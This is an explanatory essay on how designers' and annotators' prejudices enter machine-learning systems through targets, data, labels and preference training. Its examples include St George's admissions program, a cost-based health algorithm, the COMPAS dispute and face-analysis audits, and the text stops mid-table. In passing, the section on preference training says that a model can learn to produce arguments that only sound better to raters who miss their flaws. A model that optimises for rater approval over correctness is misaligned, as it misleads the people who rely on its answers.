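# Training data and human prejudice: how learning systems take on the biases of designers and annotators, and why they distort them

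## How people's judgments get into a learning system

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for learning from them, and the computer works out the rules. Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces use the resulting software to score people, and chatbots and image generators are built the same way. Nearly all the examples come from people, who wrote the text, took the pictures, kept the records and marked the answers as right or wrong. Their prejudices can enter the system through those examples. Researchers call it bias when a system systematically treats or portrays groups differently, though the word means little without a stated standard of comparison.

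### Learning from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It learns from training data, a set of examples that each have a right answer attached, called a label. Training starts with the weights at more or less random values. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the label, scores the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this millions or billions of times.

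Training lowers the average error over all the examples, so a group that supplies one example in twenty counts for about a twentieth of the score, and a model can do badly on that group with little effect on its overall score. Training also uses nothing beyond the examples, so "right" can only mean "agrees with the label". If managers wrote harsher appraisals of women than of equally good men, a model that repeats the harshness will score better than one that doesn't.

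The kinds of model differ in where a bias would show:

- A classifier sorts inputs into categories that its designers fixed in advance: spam or not, smiling or not, worth an interview or not. Most classifiers produce a score, and a person picks the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Bias shows up as different error rates, or different rates of yes, for different groups.
- An image generator turns a written description into a picture, having learned from a huge number of images with captions. No single picture of a male surgeon is a mistake. To find a bias, someone has to request "a surgeon" a few hundred times and count.
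- A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. To write a paragraph it makes a prediction, adds the predicted piece to the end, and predicts again.

Language models can take on people's prejudices even though no annotator labels their training text. The label for each position is the word that came next, so the people who wrote the text supplied the labels without knowing it. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, traces gender bias in generated text to a probable imbalance in how many training sentences link men and women with particular professions.

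The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes several further stages in developing a chatbot. Developers collect and filter text and images from across the internet, then train on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. A base language model can continue a text but has not been trained to behave as an assistant. Developers then refine it, partly on hand-picked examples and partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can often supply the reward. For most other things, the reward comes from people's preferences, and this step is called preference training. Since people can't rate every answer, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, on people's comparisons and use it to score answers. Finally, they add filters and tools, release the product,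 and keep updating it.

### Where people enter

A designer is anyone who decides a system's goal, data, training method or behaviour policy. In a large company that is a lot of people, many of whom never meet. An annotator is anyone paid or asked to label examples or compare a model's answers. The judgments of designers, annotators and the people who later use the product enter the system at six points.

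- Designers choose the goal, meaning what the model has to predict. The thing they care about is often impossible to measure, so they settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A college that wants "successful" students ends up predicting their grades.
- They choose the data. Records collected through a smartphone app, for instance, will have too few older and poorer people in them. Boston ran into this in 2012 with an app that detected potholes from the movement of drivers' phones: as Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, recounts, it undercounted potholes in neighbourhoods where fewer residents owned a smartphone.
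- Annotators supply labels. So do doctors, managers and police officers, whose routine paperwork becomes somebody's training data years later.
- Annotators also supply ratings, by saying which of two answers they prefer.
- The company writes a behaviour policy, a description of what the model should do when asked for something rude, dangerous or politically contested. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have contributed text to the company's policy, and it describes the choices involved as "inherently value-laden". The company has since rearranged the policy around five values, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026. A policy is only a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts it.
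- People use the system. A judge reads a risk score and decides what to do about it, perhaps for a purpose that the designers never had in mind. The decision produces a new record, which may well end up in the next round of training data.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the term "biased data" is too broad to help anyone fix a problem, and they give a hypothetical example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves because it had lacked examples. A colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier ones, and it rarely picks women. He collects many more rated women, but the model doesn't improve. It already had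 enough examples, but the ratings were prejudiced, and the new ones came from the same source and had the same prejudice.

Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm between the collection of data and the use of the finished product. A later version of their list, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds a seventh, "learning bias", which covers choices about the model that widen the gap in performance between groups. Inspecting the data would not reveal this bias, because it arises in training.

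Models take on people's abilities by the same routes as their prejudices, along with the limits of those abilities. A model learns to write a contract or debug a program because people did those things well in its training data, and it learns their common mistakes from the same data. It has little to learn from where people left little material, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems still do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. When rating legal arguments, an annotator who can't spot a flaw will reward the argument that sounds better, and preference training will then teach the model to produce more arguments like it. An automatic check avoids this problem because whether a proof or program passes doesn't depend on the annotator's ability. The limits of human judgment therefore probably matter most where that judgment is the only test available,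 as it tends to be for questions about how to treat people.

### The mirror claim

The most common explanation of how prejudice gets into a model is that the model mirrors its data. Programmers have long said "garbage in, garbage out", and the law professor Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), adapted the phrase to software that predicts which defendants will be arrested again. "All prediction functions like a mirror," she writes. It finds patterns in the past and projects them forward, so an unequal past must produce unequal predictions. She thinks this is just as true of a judge's hunch, which she calls a cloudier reflection. The computer scientist Hugues Bersini used the same image in November 2026, when he told The Brussels Times, in *Is AI racist?*, that AI has no feelings or intentions and is "a reflection of our humanity".

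As a starting point the claim is a good one, and there is a mathematical reason for it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 training images of some occupation show a woman, and that a model must state the probability *p* that the next image will show one, with nothing else to go on. The usual error score charges −log *p* when the image shows a woman and −log(1 − *p*) when it shows a man. The average charge is therefore

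−0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at exactly *p* = 0.3. A model that has learned well states the proportion in its data. It has no reason to state any other, fairer or less fair.

People go wrong when they read the claim as a guarantee and conclude that a model shows the world as it is, or that clean data would be enough to make the model fair. The claim can fail in three ways.

The data may already misrepresent the world. *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models* (2020) points out that a system's predictions primarily reflect the truth about its data. For example, two districts of equal size might each have 100 offences, but police patrol one more heavily and make 40 arrests there, against 20 in the other. A model trained on the arrests will rate people in the first district as twice the risk, which matches the arrest record even though both districts have the same amount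 of crime. Mayson distinguishes this case from one in which offending really does differ between groups, because the remedies differ. A distorted record needs correcting, and she argues that if it can't be corrected, it shouldn't be used for prediction. If the record is accurate, no adjustment to the data or the model will remove the difference, and courts need to change how they respond to risk.

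Prejudiced decisions don't always distort the data in the expected direction. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) call the slogan folk wisdom and describe a theoretical case in which it fails. Suppose officers search members of one group on weaker suspicion than others. Fewer of those searches will find anything, so a model trained on the search results can rate that group as lower risk. This result depends on using labels that record what each search found. A model trained to predict whom the officers would search would copy the officers' prejudice.

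Training itself can also change the proportions. When a bias is larger in a model's outputs than in its training data, the increase is called bias amplification. One cause is the way a system chooses its output. In the example above, the model may have learned the 30% perfectly, but a system that always returns the most likely answer will show a man every time, so the share of women drops from 30% to zero. Voting has a weaker effect. If a system draws five times from a 30/70 split and goes with the majority, it shows a woman about 16% of the time. Any step that enlarges a majority in this way is called sharpening, and it can happen without anyone being prejudiced.

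A system can also form biases that its data lacked. As part of their argument that language models do not simply mirror human bias, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite models that came to favour some invented social groups over others. They also hold that language models usually exaggerate the biases of the people they learned from, and conclude that cleaner data is worth having but unlikely to be enough.

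A weaker form of the mirror claim survives all three objections. Bersini includes the algorithms as well as the data in the reflection, and in that sense everything in a model does come from people somewhere. But this doesn't help someone decide whether to replace the data, the labels or the training method.

### Three yardsticks

Measuring bias requires a standard of comparison. Three are in common use: the world as it is, the training data, and a norm such as equal treatment. In an invented example where these differ, women make up 40% of the workforce in an occupation but appear in only 30% of the training images of it. When asked for pictures of people doing the job, the finished model shows a woman 16% of the time.

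| Yardstick | Women, by that yardstick | Women in the model's outputs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world (workforce) | 40% | 16% | 24 points |
| The training data | 30% | 16% | 14 points |
| A norm of equal numbers | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

All three shortfalls are correct, so two people who quote different ones may not disagree about any facts. The middle row lets us divide the responsibility between the data and the model. Of the 24 points between the workforce and the outputs, the data account for 10 (from 40 to 30) and the model for 14 (from 30 to 16). An auditor who compared the outputs only with the workforce would see one large gap and might well tell the developer to find better pictures.

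The 10-point and 14-point figures show where the gap lies, but they are poor predictors of what a repair would achieve. Suppose the model's 14 points come from the five-draw vote described above. If the developer raises the share of women in the images to 40% and leaves the vote alone, the share of women in the outputs rises to about 32%. Fixing a 10-point problem therefore gains 16 points, but the outputs still fall short of the workforce. In a real system, nobody knows the rule so exactly. According to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of how models change during training, practitioners can't yet work out which changes to the data would produce the outputs they want, so they change something, retrain and measure again.

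This leaves open what the number ought to be. Someone who wants pictures to inform people about the occupation will say 40%, and must then specify the country and year. Someone who worries that each picture teaches children who belongs in the job may prefer 50%, because there is no reason to favour either sex when drawing nobody in particular. Suresh and Guttag raise the same question about image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so a search that matched reality would have returned almost nothing but men. Google chose to show more women than that. Suresh and Guttag hold that the people affected should have a say in such a judgment, even where it goes against data that describe the world perfectly. Xiang makes the similar point that a system that reflects an unjust society accurately will still show its injustice.

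The answer may also depend on what the output is for. A picture of an imaginary engineer makes no claim about any actual person, so moving the share from 40% to 50% doesn't obviously wrong anyone. A risk score is a claim about a particular defendant, and Mayson objects to adjusting it to reach a preferred total, since the result would match neither the data nor any known fact. Decisions about individuals are often expected to treat like cases equally, and a shared total can't show whether a system does this. A paired test comes closer. The tester submits the same job application twice, changing only a cue to the applicant's group, such as the name, and compares the results.

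## Choosing what the system should predict

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. It interviewed the rest and offered places to about 70% of them. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who screened the forms, thought a computer could do the screening faster and more consistently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants, then wrote a program to give the same grades. In 1979 the school graded applicants both by program and by hand, and the grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the first screening.

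The program also marked applicants down for being foreign or female. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. When internal reviewers noticed rules of this kind, Franglen told them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the law against racial discrimination. The Commission published its report in February 1988, and the school accepted that the bias was proven, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that up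 to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race.

Franglen wrote the rules by hand, so this wasn't machine learning, but like the designer of any learning system, he first had to decide what to predict. He chose to predict the selectors' decisions rather than who would pass the exams or make a good doctor. Given that goal, a penalty for foreign names counted as accurate, and the 1979 trial could only confirm it. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and reflected what was already in the system. They also note that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools: 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Selectors at other schools, who hadn't written down their rules, may well have been more biased.

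A model trained on past decisions can sometimes be less prejudiced than the people who made them. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), the economist Bo Cowgill theorizes that this depends on the human decisions being noisy. Suppose that screeners look down on graduates of obscure colleges but are inconsistent, so a few of these graduates get through by luck. A model that learns from how those few did at interview has evidence that the screeners never used. In Cowgill's study of résumé screening, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, the candidates that machine learning picked were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer. The gains came from candidates without the usual credentials, such as a referral or a degree from an elite college. The program at St George's could not have improved on its assessors in this way, because it was built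 to predict their grades, not what happened to applicants afterwards.

### Cost in place of illness

Most designers choose a proxy for their real goal from the records they already have, without meaning to copy anyone's opinion. This causes bias when the proxy differs from the goal more for some groups than for others.

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the extra care most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one that predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost was a reasonable first idea, because sick people cost more than healthy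 ones and insurers already record every payment.

Outsiders can rarely compare a commercial algorithm's scores with the medical records of the people scored. Obermeyer and colleagues had both for patients at an academic hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in the study. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, whereas the two groups would have been about equally ill if the score had measured need. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for White patients, according to a summary by NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation. Their high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure were also more severe, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to how doctors record diagnoses.

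The algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its designers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year according to Healthcare Dive's report of the study. Accurate cost predictions therefore placed Black patients too low in a ranking of need.

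Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black people made up about 12% of the sample, so they were already over-represented among those chosen, and an auditor who compared only selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. It then worked with the researchers to change the target, combining predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this removed more than four-fifths of the bias. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, but it tracks illness much more closely than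 cost does.

### Arrest in place of crime

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Judges see the scores when they decide on bail and, in some places, sentences. Its maker, Northpointe, wrote in a guide for practitioners that the scale predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years (quoted in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*). In practice, the evidence of a new offence is a new arrest.

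A judge deciding on bail mostly wants to know whether the defendant will commit a violent crime, and rearrest differs from that in two ways. Rearrest includes minor offences, such as possessing drugs, which designers accept because violent rearrests are rare and a model needs many examples to learn from. It also leaves out everyone the police didn't catch and includes some people who did nothing. The second difference matters more for bias, because the police don't catch everyone at the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black Americans make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. They argue that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, though not of rearrest.

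With a target like this, extra information can make the predictions worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider whether to include a defendant's neighbourhood in the model. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences than the one from a lightly policed neighbourhood, because the police there catch a larger share of offences, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, and a developer who tests it only against arrests will see an improvement.

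Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and argue that models of this kind are more biased than their data. They took a public dataset of 60,789 COMPAS records, labeled the higher scores "high risk", and trained a logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, to predict that label. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

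The experiment supports a narrower claim than the article makes. The model was trained to predict COMPAS's own score, and the dataset didn't record who was arrested again. The experiment therefore showed that a copy of COMPAS had a larger racial gap than COMPAS did, which tells us little about whether COMPAS enlarged a gap in arrests. The explanation given is that a model trained to predict a biased outcome accurately will rely on traits that correlate with being Black. That would explain why the copy reproduced COMPAS's gap, but not why it widened it.

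A cutoff could account for the widening. Suppose that 70% of defendants with long records and 20% of those with short records are labeled high risk. If 40% of people in group A and 20% in group B have long records, then 40% of group A and 30% of group B are labeled high risk. Even a model that learns these percentages perfectly will flag everyone with a long record and nobody else if it flags only people whose chance of a high-risk label is above one-half. It will therefore flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B, which widens the ratio from 4 to 3 in the labels to 2 to 1 in the predictions. This is sharpening again, and it would happen whether or not the label was biased.

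### Three meanings of "fair"

Having settled on a target, a designer still has to say what would make the predictions fair. The main candidates are these:

- **Equal selection rates.** The system gives the same share of each group a particular result, such as a job interview or a high-risk rating. American employment regulators apply a looser version, the 80% rule. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give an example: if the most successful group gets offers 25% of the time, every other group should get them at least 20% of the time.
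- **Equal error rates.** Of the people who would not be rearrested, the system wrongly flags the same share in each group. Of those who would be, it misses the same share.
- **Equal meaning of a score.** Of the people rated high risk, the same share in each group goes on to be rearrested.

All three sound like things a fair system should have. But when one group is rearrested more often than another, no realistic system can have them all, and the reason is arithmetic. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group:

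- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who are in fact rearrested.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. Equal meaning of a score requires this to match across groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the system failed to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the system flagged anyway. These are the false alarms.

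In a group of *N* people, *pN* are rearrested, and the system flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them correctly. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who were not rearrested gives the rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

When a system's positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same in every group, only the base rate can make the false positive rate differ between groups. For example, a system might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. It would then wrongly flag 150 of the 500 negatives in the first group (30%) and 60 of the 800 in the second (7.5%).

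| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 150 | 60 |
| Not rearrested in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. This disparity arises without anyone designing it, because group A has more flags, and so more wrong ones, spread over fewer people who will stay out of trouble.

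The designer can equalise the false alarm rates, but only by giving up something else. Raising group B's false alarm rate to 30% while still catching 140 of its 200 means wrongly flagging another 180 people. "High risk" would then mean a 70% chance of rearrest in group A and a 37% chance in group B. Equal selection rates also have a drawback. If the system flags 500 people in each group, at least 300 of those in group B will be false alarms, since only 200 people there are rearrested. The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

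### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores and reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend over two years were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both races and that a given score meant the same thing for each. Corbett-Davies and colleagues supported the company on the statistics in 2017, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recount, finding that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of rearrest in both groups. They said more Black defendants had high scores partly because more of them had prior arrests, which help to predict reoffending. They also warned that imposing equal rates on the two groups would reduce public safety somewhat.

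The formula shows how both sides could be right about their numbers. ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared what the scores meant, and because base rates differed between races, one of the two had to be unequal. They disagreed about which error matters. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has good reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge wants a score of 8 to mean the same thing for every defendant, and would otherwise have to interpret it differently by race. Megan Stevenson, who has studied risk assessment in Kentucky's courts, doesn't count unequal false positive rates as racial bias. But she says anyone troubled by them has a reason to question locking people up on the basis of risk at all, whether a judge or a formula estimates it.

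Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject a premise that both sides share. The *p* in the formula is a rate of rearrest, and no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. If the police catch Black offenders more often, some or all of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the same score can indicate equal chances of rearrest across groups but different chances of committing a crime. A correction that makes the model worse at predicting arrests might then not reduce public safety. They accept that it could also overcorrect, depending on how biased the arrest data are.

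Their own test doesn't settle how much a correction would reduce safety. They adjusted a model until it rated Black defendants and other defendants high risk at nearly the same rate, then checked it against two years of follow-up records. The number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250. Among other defendants, wrong high-risk ratings fell from 27 to 1 and wrong low-risk ratings rose from 124 to 171. Wrong high-risk ratings almost vanished in both groups, probably because the adjusted model rated hardly anyone high risk. That equalizes the selection rates, but it is a poor basis for estimating how a milder correction would affect safety.

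The dispute also shows why designers have to choose the target before the fairness criterion. Criteria based on error rates or the meaning of a score assume the label is correct, so they can't reveal that it is wrong. The hospital algorithm would have looked acceptable to an auditor who checked its predictions against actual costs. Kusner and Loftus likewise point out that a lender can treat everyone who repays alike, disabled or not, and still pass on the prejudice of employers who made it harder for disabled people to repay. Selection rates don't depend on the label, but they ignore real differences in need or behaviour, and in the hospital case they were misleading about which group was disadvantaged.

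### Biased programmers or biased data

A designer's prejudices might also enter through the code, whatever the system is meant to predict. Kusner and Loftus argue that the shortage of women and minorities in software engineering "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". If they are right, more diverse teams should write fairer code. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?*, a field experiment on about 400 machine-learning engineers.

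Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp in machine learning, where the task was a graded assignment. Another 60 were freelancers hired through an online platform. The bootcamp participants averaged only 1.2 years of work experience, but 31% had already worked as software engineers for a well-known company. Every engineer was asked to write a program that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, and to apply it to 20,000 people outside the training data. The details and scores came from an international survey of adult skills by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because the researchers had everyone's real test score, they could check every prediction without relying on a manager's opinion of who was good at maths.

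They assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

1. The control group received skewed training data. The plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in *Biased Programmers?*, registered before the results came in describes this as a "dataset of convenience", with people selected in a way that fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths and was biased against women.
2. The second group received representative data.
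3. The third group received the skewed data with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth group received the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

Within each group the researchers also varied the rewards, for example by changing how accurate a student's program had to be to pass and how much extra credit the student could earn. The engineers took an implicit association test on gender and careers, which measures how fast someone pairs words such as women's names with words for work or home. To measure bias, the researchers compared the assignment's 8.2 million predictions with the real scores and also ran paired tests on gender.

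Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias in the predictions to the skewed training data. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who had it worked longer hours and responded more to the rewards. The researchers think this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. If that is right, a company that saves money by using worse data will also get less from its engineers.

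The engineers' own characteristics mattered much less than the popular theory predicts. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores for implicit bias wrote less biased code. The headline of VentureBeat's press report, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, contradicts the article itself, which says that individuals in all groups were about equally biased. However, two men's prediction errors were more likely to be similar than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's program with a woman's cancelled out more of the error than averaging two men's programs. This is an argument for mixed teams, but the benefit comes from combining predictions, so a company that uses one woman's program alone should not expect it to be fairer.

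The inexpensive remedies had mixed results. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper reduced bias in the programs of engineers who understood it. But most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those from engineers who got only the reminder.

Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of these findings may be specific to the one task they studied. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or about 20 people across four groups, so the lack of a difference for them is very weak evidence that none exists. The result for women is firmer, since they made up 29% of the sample. The 2020 paper is a four-page summary of a longer manuscript, and Cowgill's curriculum vitae (2026) still lists only the 2020 conference version.

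The bigger limit is that the researchers had already chosen an objectively measurable target. None of the 400 engineers could decide to predict a teacher's opinion of someone's ability instead. So the experiment suggests that an engineer's prejudices do little harm once somebody else has set the goal and supplied the data. It didn't test whether prejudice affects the choice of goal, which is where Franglen went wrong.

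### What to put in writing

Many staff at St George's never learned what was in the program, and those who did kept quiet about the bias. Lowry and Macpherson report that both groups were criticized. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selection should find out what such a program does, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. A designer can make this possible by writing down the answers to some questions about the target before anyone collects data, and having somebody else read them.

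1. What decision will the prediction inform, and what would the person deciding ideally want to know? For the hospital programme this is who would benefit most from extra care. "Risk" is too vague to count as an answer.
2. What will the model predict instead, and for whom could the two come apart? The answer should name groups and reasons, such as patients who cost less because they have trouble getting treated.
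3. Whose decisions produce the label? If it records what selectors, police officers or managers decided, is there a later result that depends less on them?
4. Can a better measure be had for a small sample? A few hundred careful assessments won't train a large model, but they may be enough to compare people with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for choosing between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, and needed only 1,024 patients to find the least biased one.
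5. Will anyone be able to check the results by group? After St George's, the Commission wanted the national application form to ask about racial origin, because nobody could tell whether a school was turning away minorities without knowing how many had applied.
6. Which fairness criterion will the system meet, which will it fail, and who bears the resulting errors? With unequal base rates there will be a failure to name.
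7. Should anyone build this at all? Kusner and Loftus count it as a warning sign when ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information available, or when earlier corrections failed because people changed their behaviour to get round them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider drug arrests so skewed by race that nobody should use them to predict reoffending.

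## Checking the data before training

A data set can misrepresent the world before anyone labels it. People have already decided whose photographs to collect, what to mention, whom to hire or arrest, and which web pages to throw away. Each of these decisions can distort the data, so a designer has to check for each distortion separately, preferably before training.

### Who is missing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) retells a story about Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had records of famous people from that period. The inference would be wrong even if every record were correct.

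The best-known case of a missing group comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people by sex from photographs. Light-skinned people made up 86% of one collection of faces commonly used for such tests, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own, with 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of light-skinned men but as many as 34.7% of dark-skinned women. The gap would have been smaller if they had compared only women with men, or only dark-skinned people with light-skinned people.

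When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at the Chinese company Megvii and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. IBM and Microsoft have since stopped offering the feature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found in 2019 that many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for White ones. The most accurate programs had much smaller gaps.

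For language models, the most obvious gap in the training data is between languages. The training text that developers have disclosed is often at least 90% English, according to *Position*, though some powerful recent models, such as DeepSeek's, also learn from a great deal of Chinese. Outsiders can count the languages only if they have access to the text, and *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) points out that they have no such access for GPT-4o or Llama 3.

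### What people bother to write down

Even a data set that includes everyone will leave out what its writers thought too obvious to mention. Gordon and Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time".

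Accidents allow a rough comparison with official figures. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. The web text contained 269,158 mentions of motorcycle crashes and 603,933 of plane crashes. That is fewer than three mentions per motorcycle crash and more than 7,000 per plane crash. The text also covers other years and countries, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

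Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what they expect the reader to know and dwell on what they find interesting or valuable. This matters for prejudice when people treat the same detail as unremarkable for one group but worth mentioning for another, as they may when captions mention someone's gender.

Earlier work had repeatedly found that small language models exaggerate reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colour of objects and found that very large ones overcame some of this bias.

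Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions from which models learn to connect images with words. People writing captions rarely mention where things are or what is absent. Someone photographing a cat beside a dog writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog" or "no parrots". In LAION, a collection of two billion web captions, an estimated 0.1% describe where one thing is in relation to another, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". Models trained on LAION did little better than chance on questions about position, and enlarging the model or the data barely helped. OpenAI's o1, a commercial model from 2024, got 97.6% of those questions right but only 64.7% of the ones involving "not". Its training data are secret, so its high score on position could have come from scale or from captions written to describe position.

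Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used image collection, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% referred to before or after. When the researchers explicitly asked for these, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Asking for longer captions didn't have this effect, and asking for counts produced counts but no negations. So designers need to know what their data lacks before they can ask annotators for it.

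A designer can check how often something appears in the data by searching for words that suggest it, reading 100 of the hits and estimating how many are real examples. The reading is necessary because a matching word can mislead. In LAION, 8.8% of captions contained a counting word, but only an estimated 1.7% counted anything visible in the picture.

### Testing text for associations

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) presents a way to measure whether a text associates a group with good or bad things, which word counts don't reveal. It adapts the implicit association test, the timed word-pairing test that Cowgill's engineers took, to word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a long list of numbers, calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between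 two lists measures their similarity, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The test has four steps.

1. Choose two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones.
2. Give each target word a score: its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones.
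3. Subtract the average insect score from the average flower score, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. This is the effect size, which can't exceed 2.
4. Divide the target words into two equal sets in every possible way. The share of divisions that give a larger difference than the real one is the *p*-value.

Here is an invented example with three words in each set.

| Word | Similarity to pleasant | Similarity to unpleasant | Score |
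|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.35 | 0.10 | +0.25 |
| tulip | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| daisy | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
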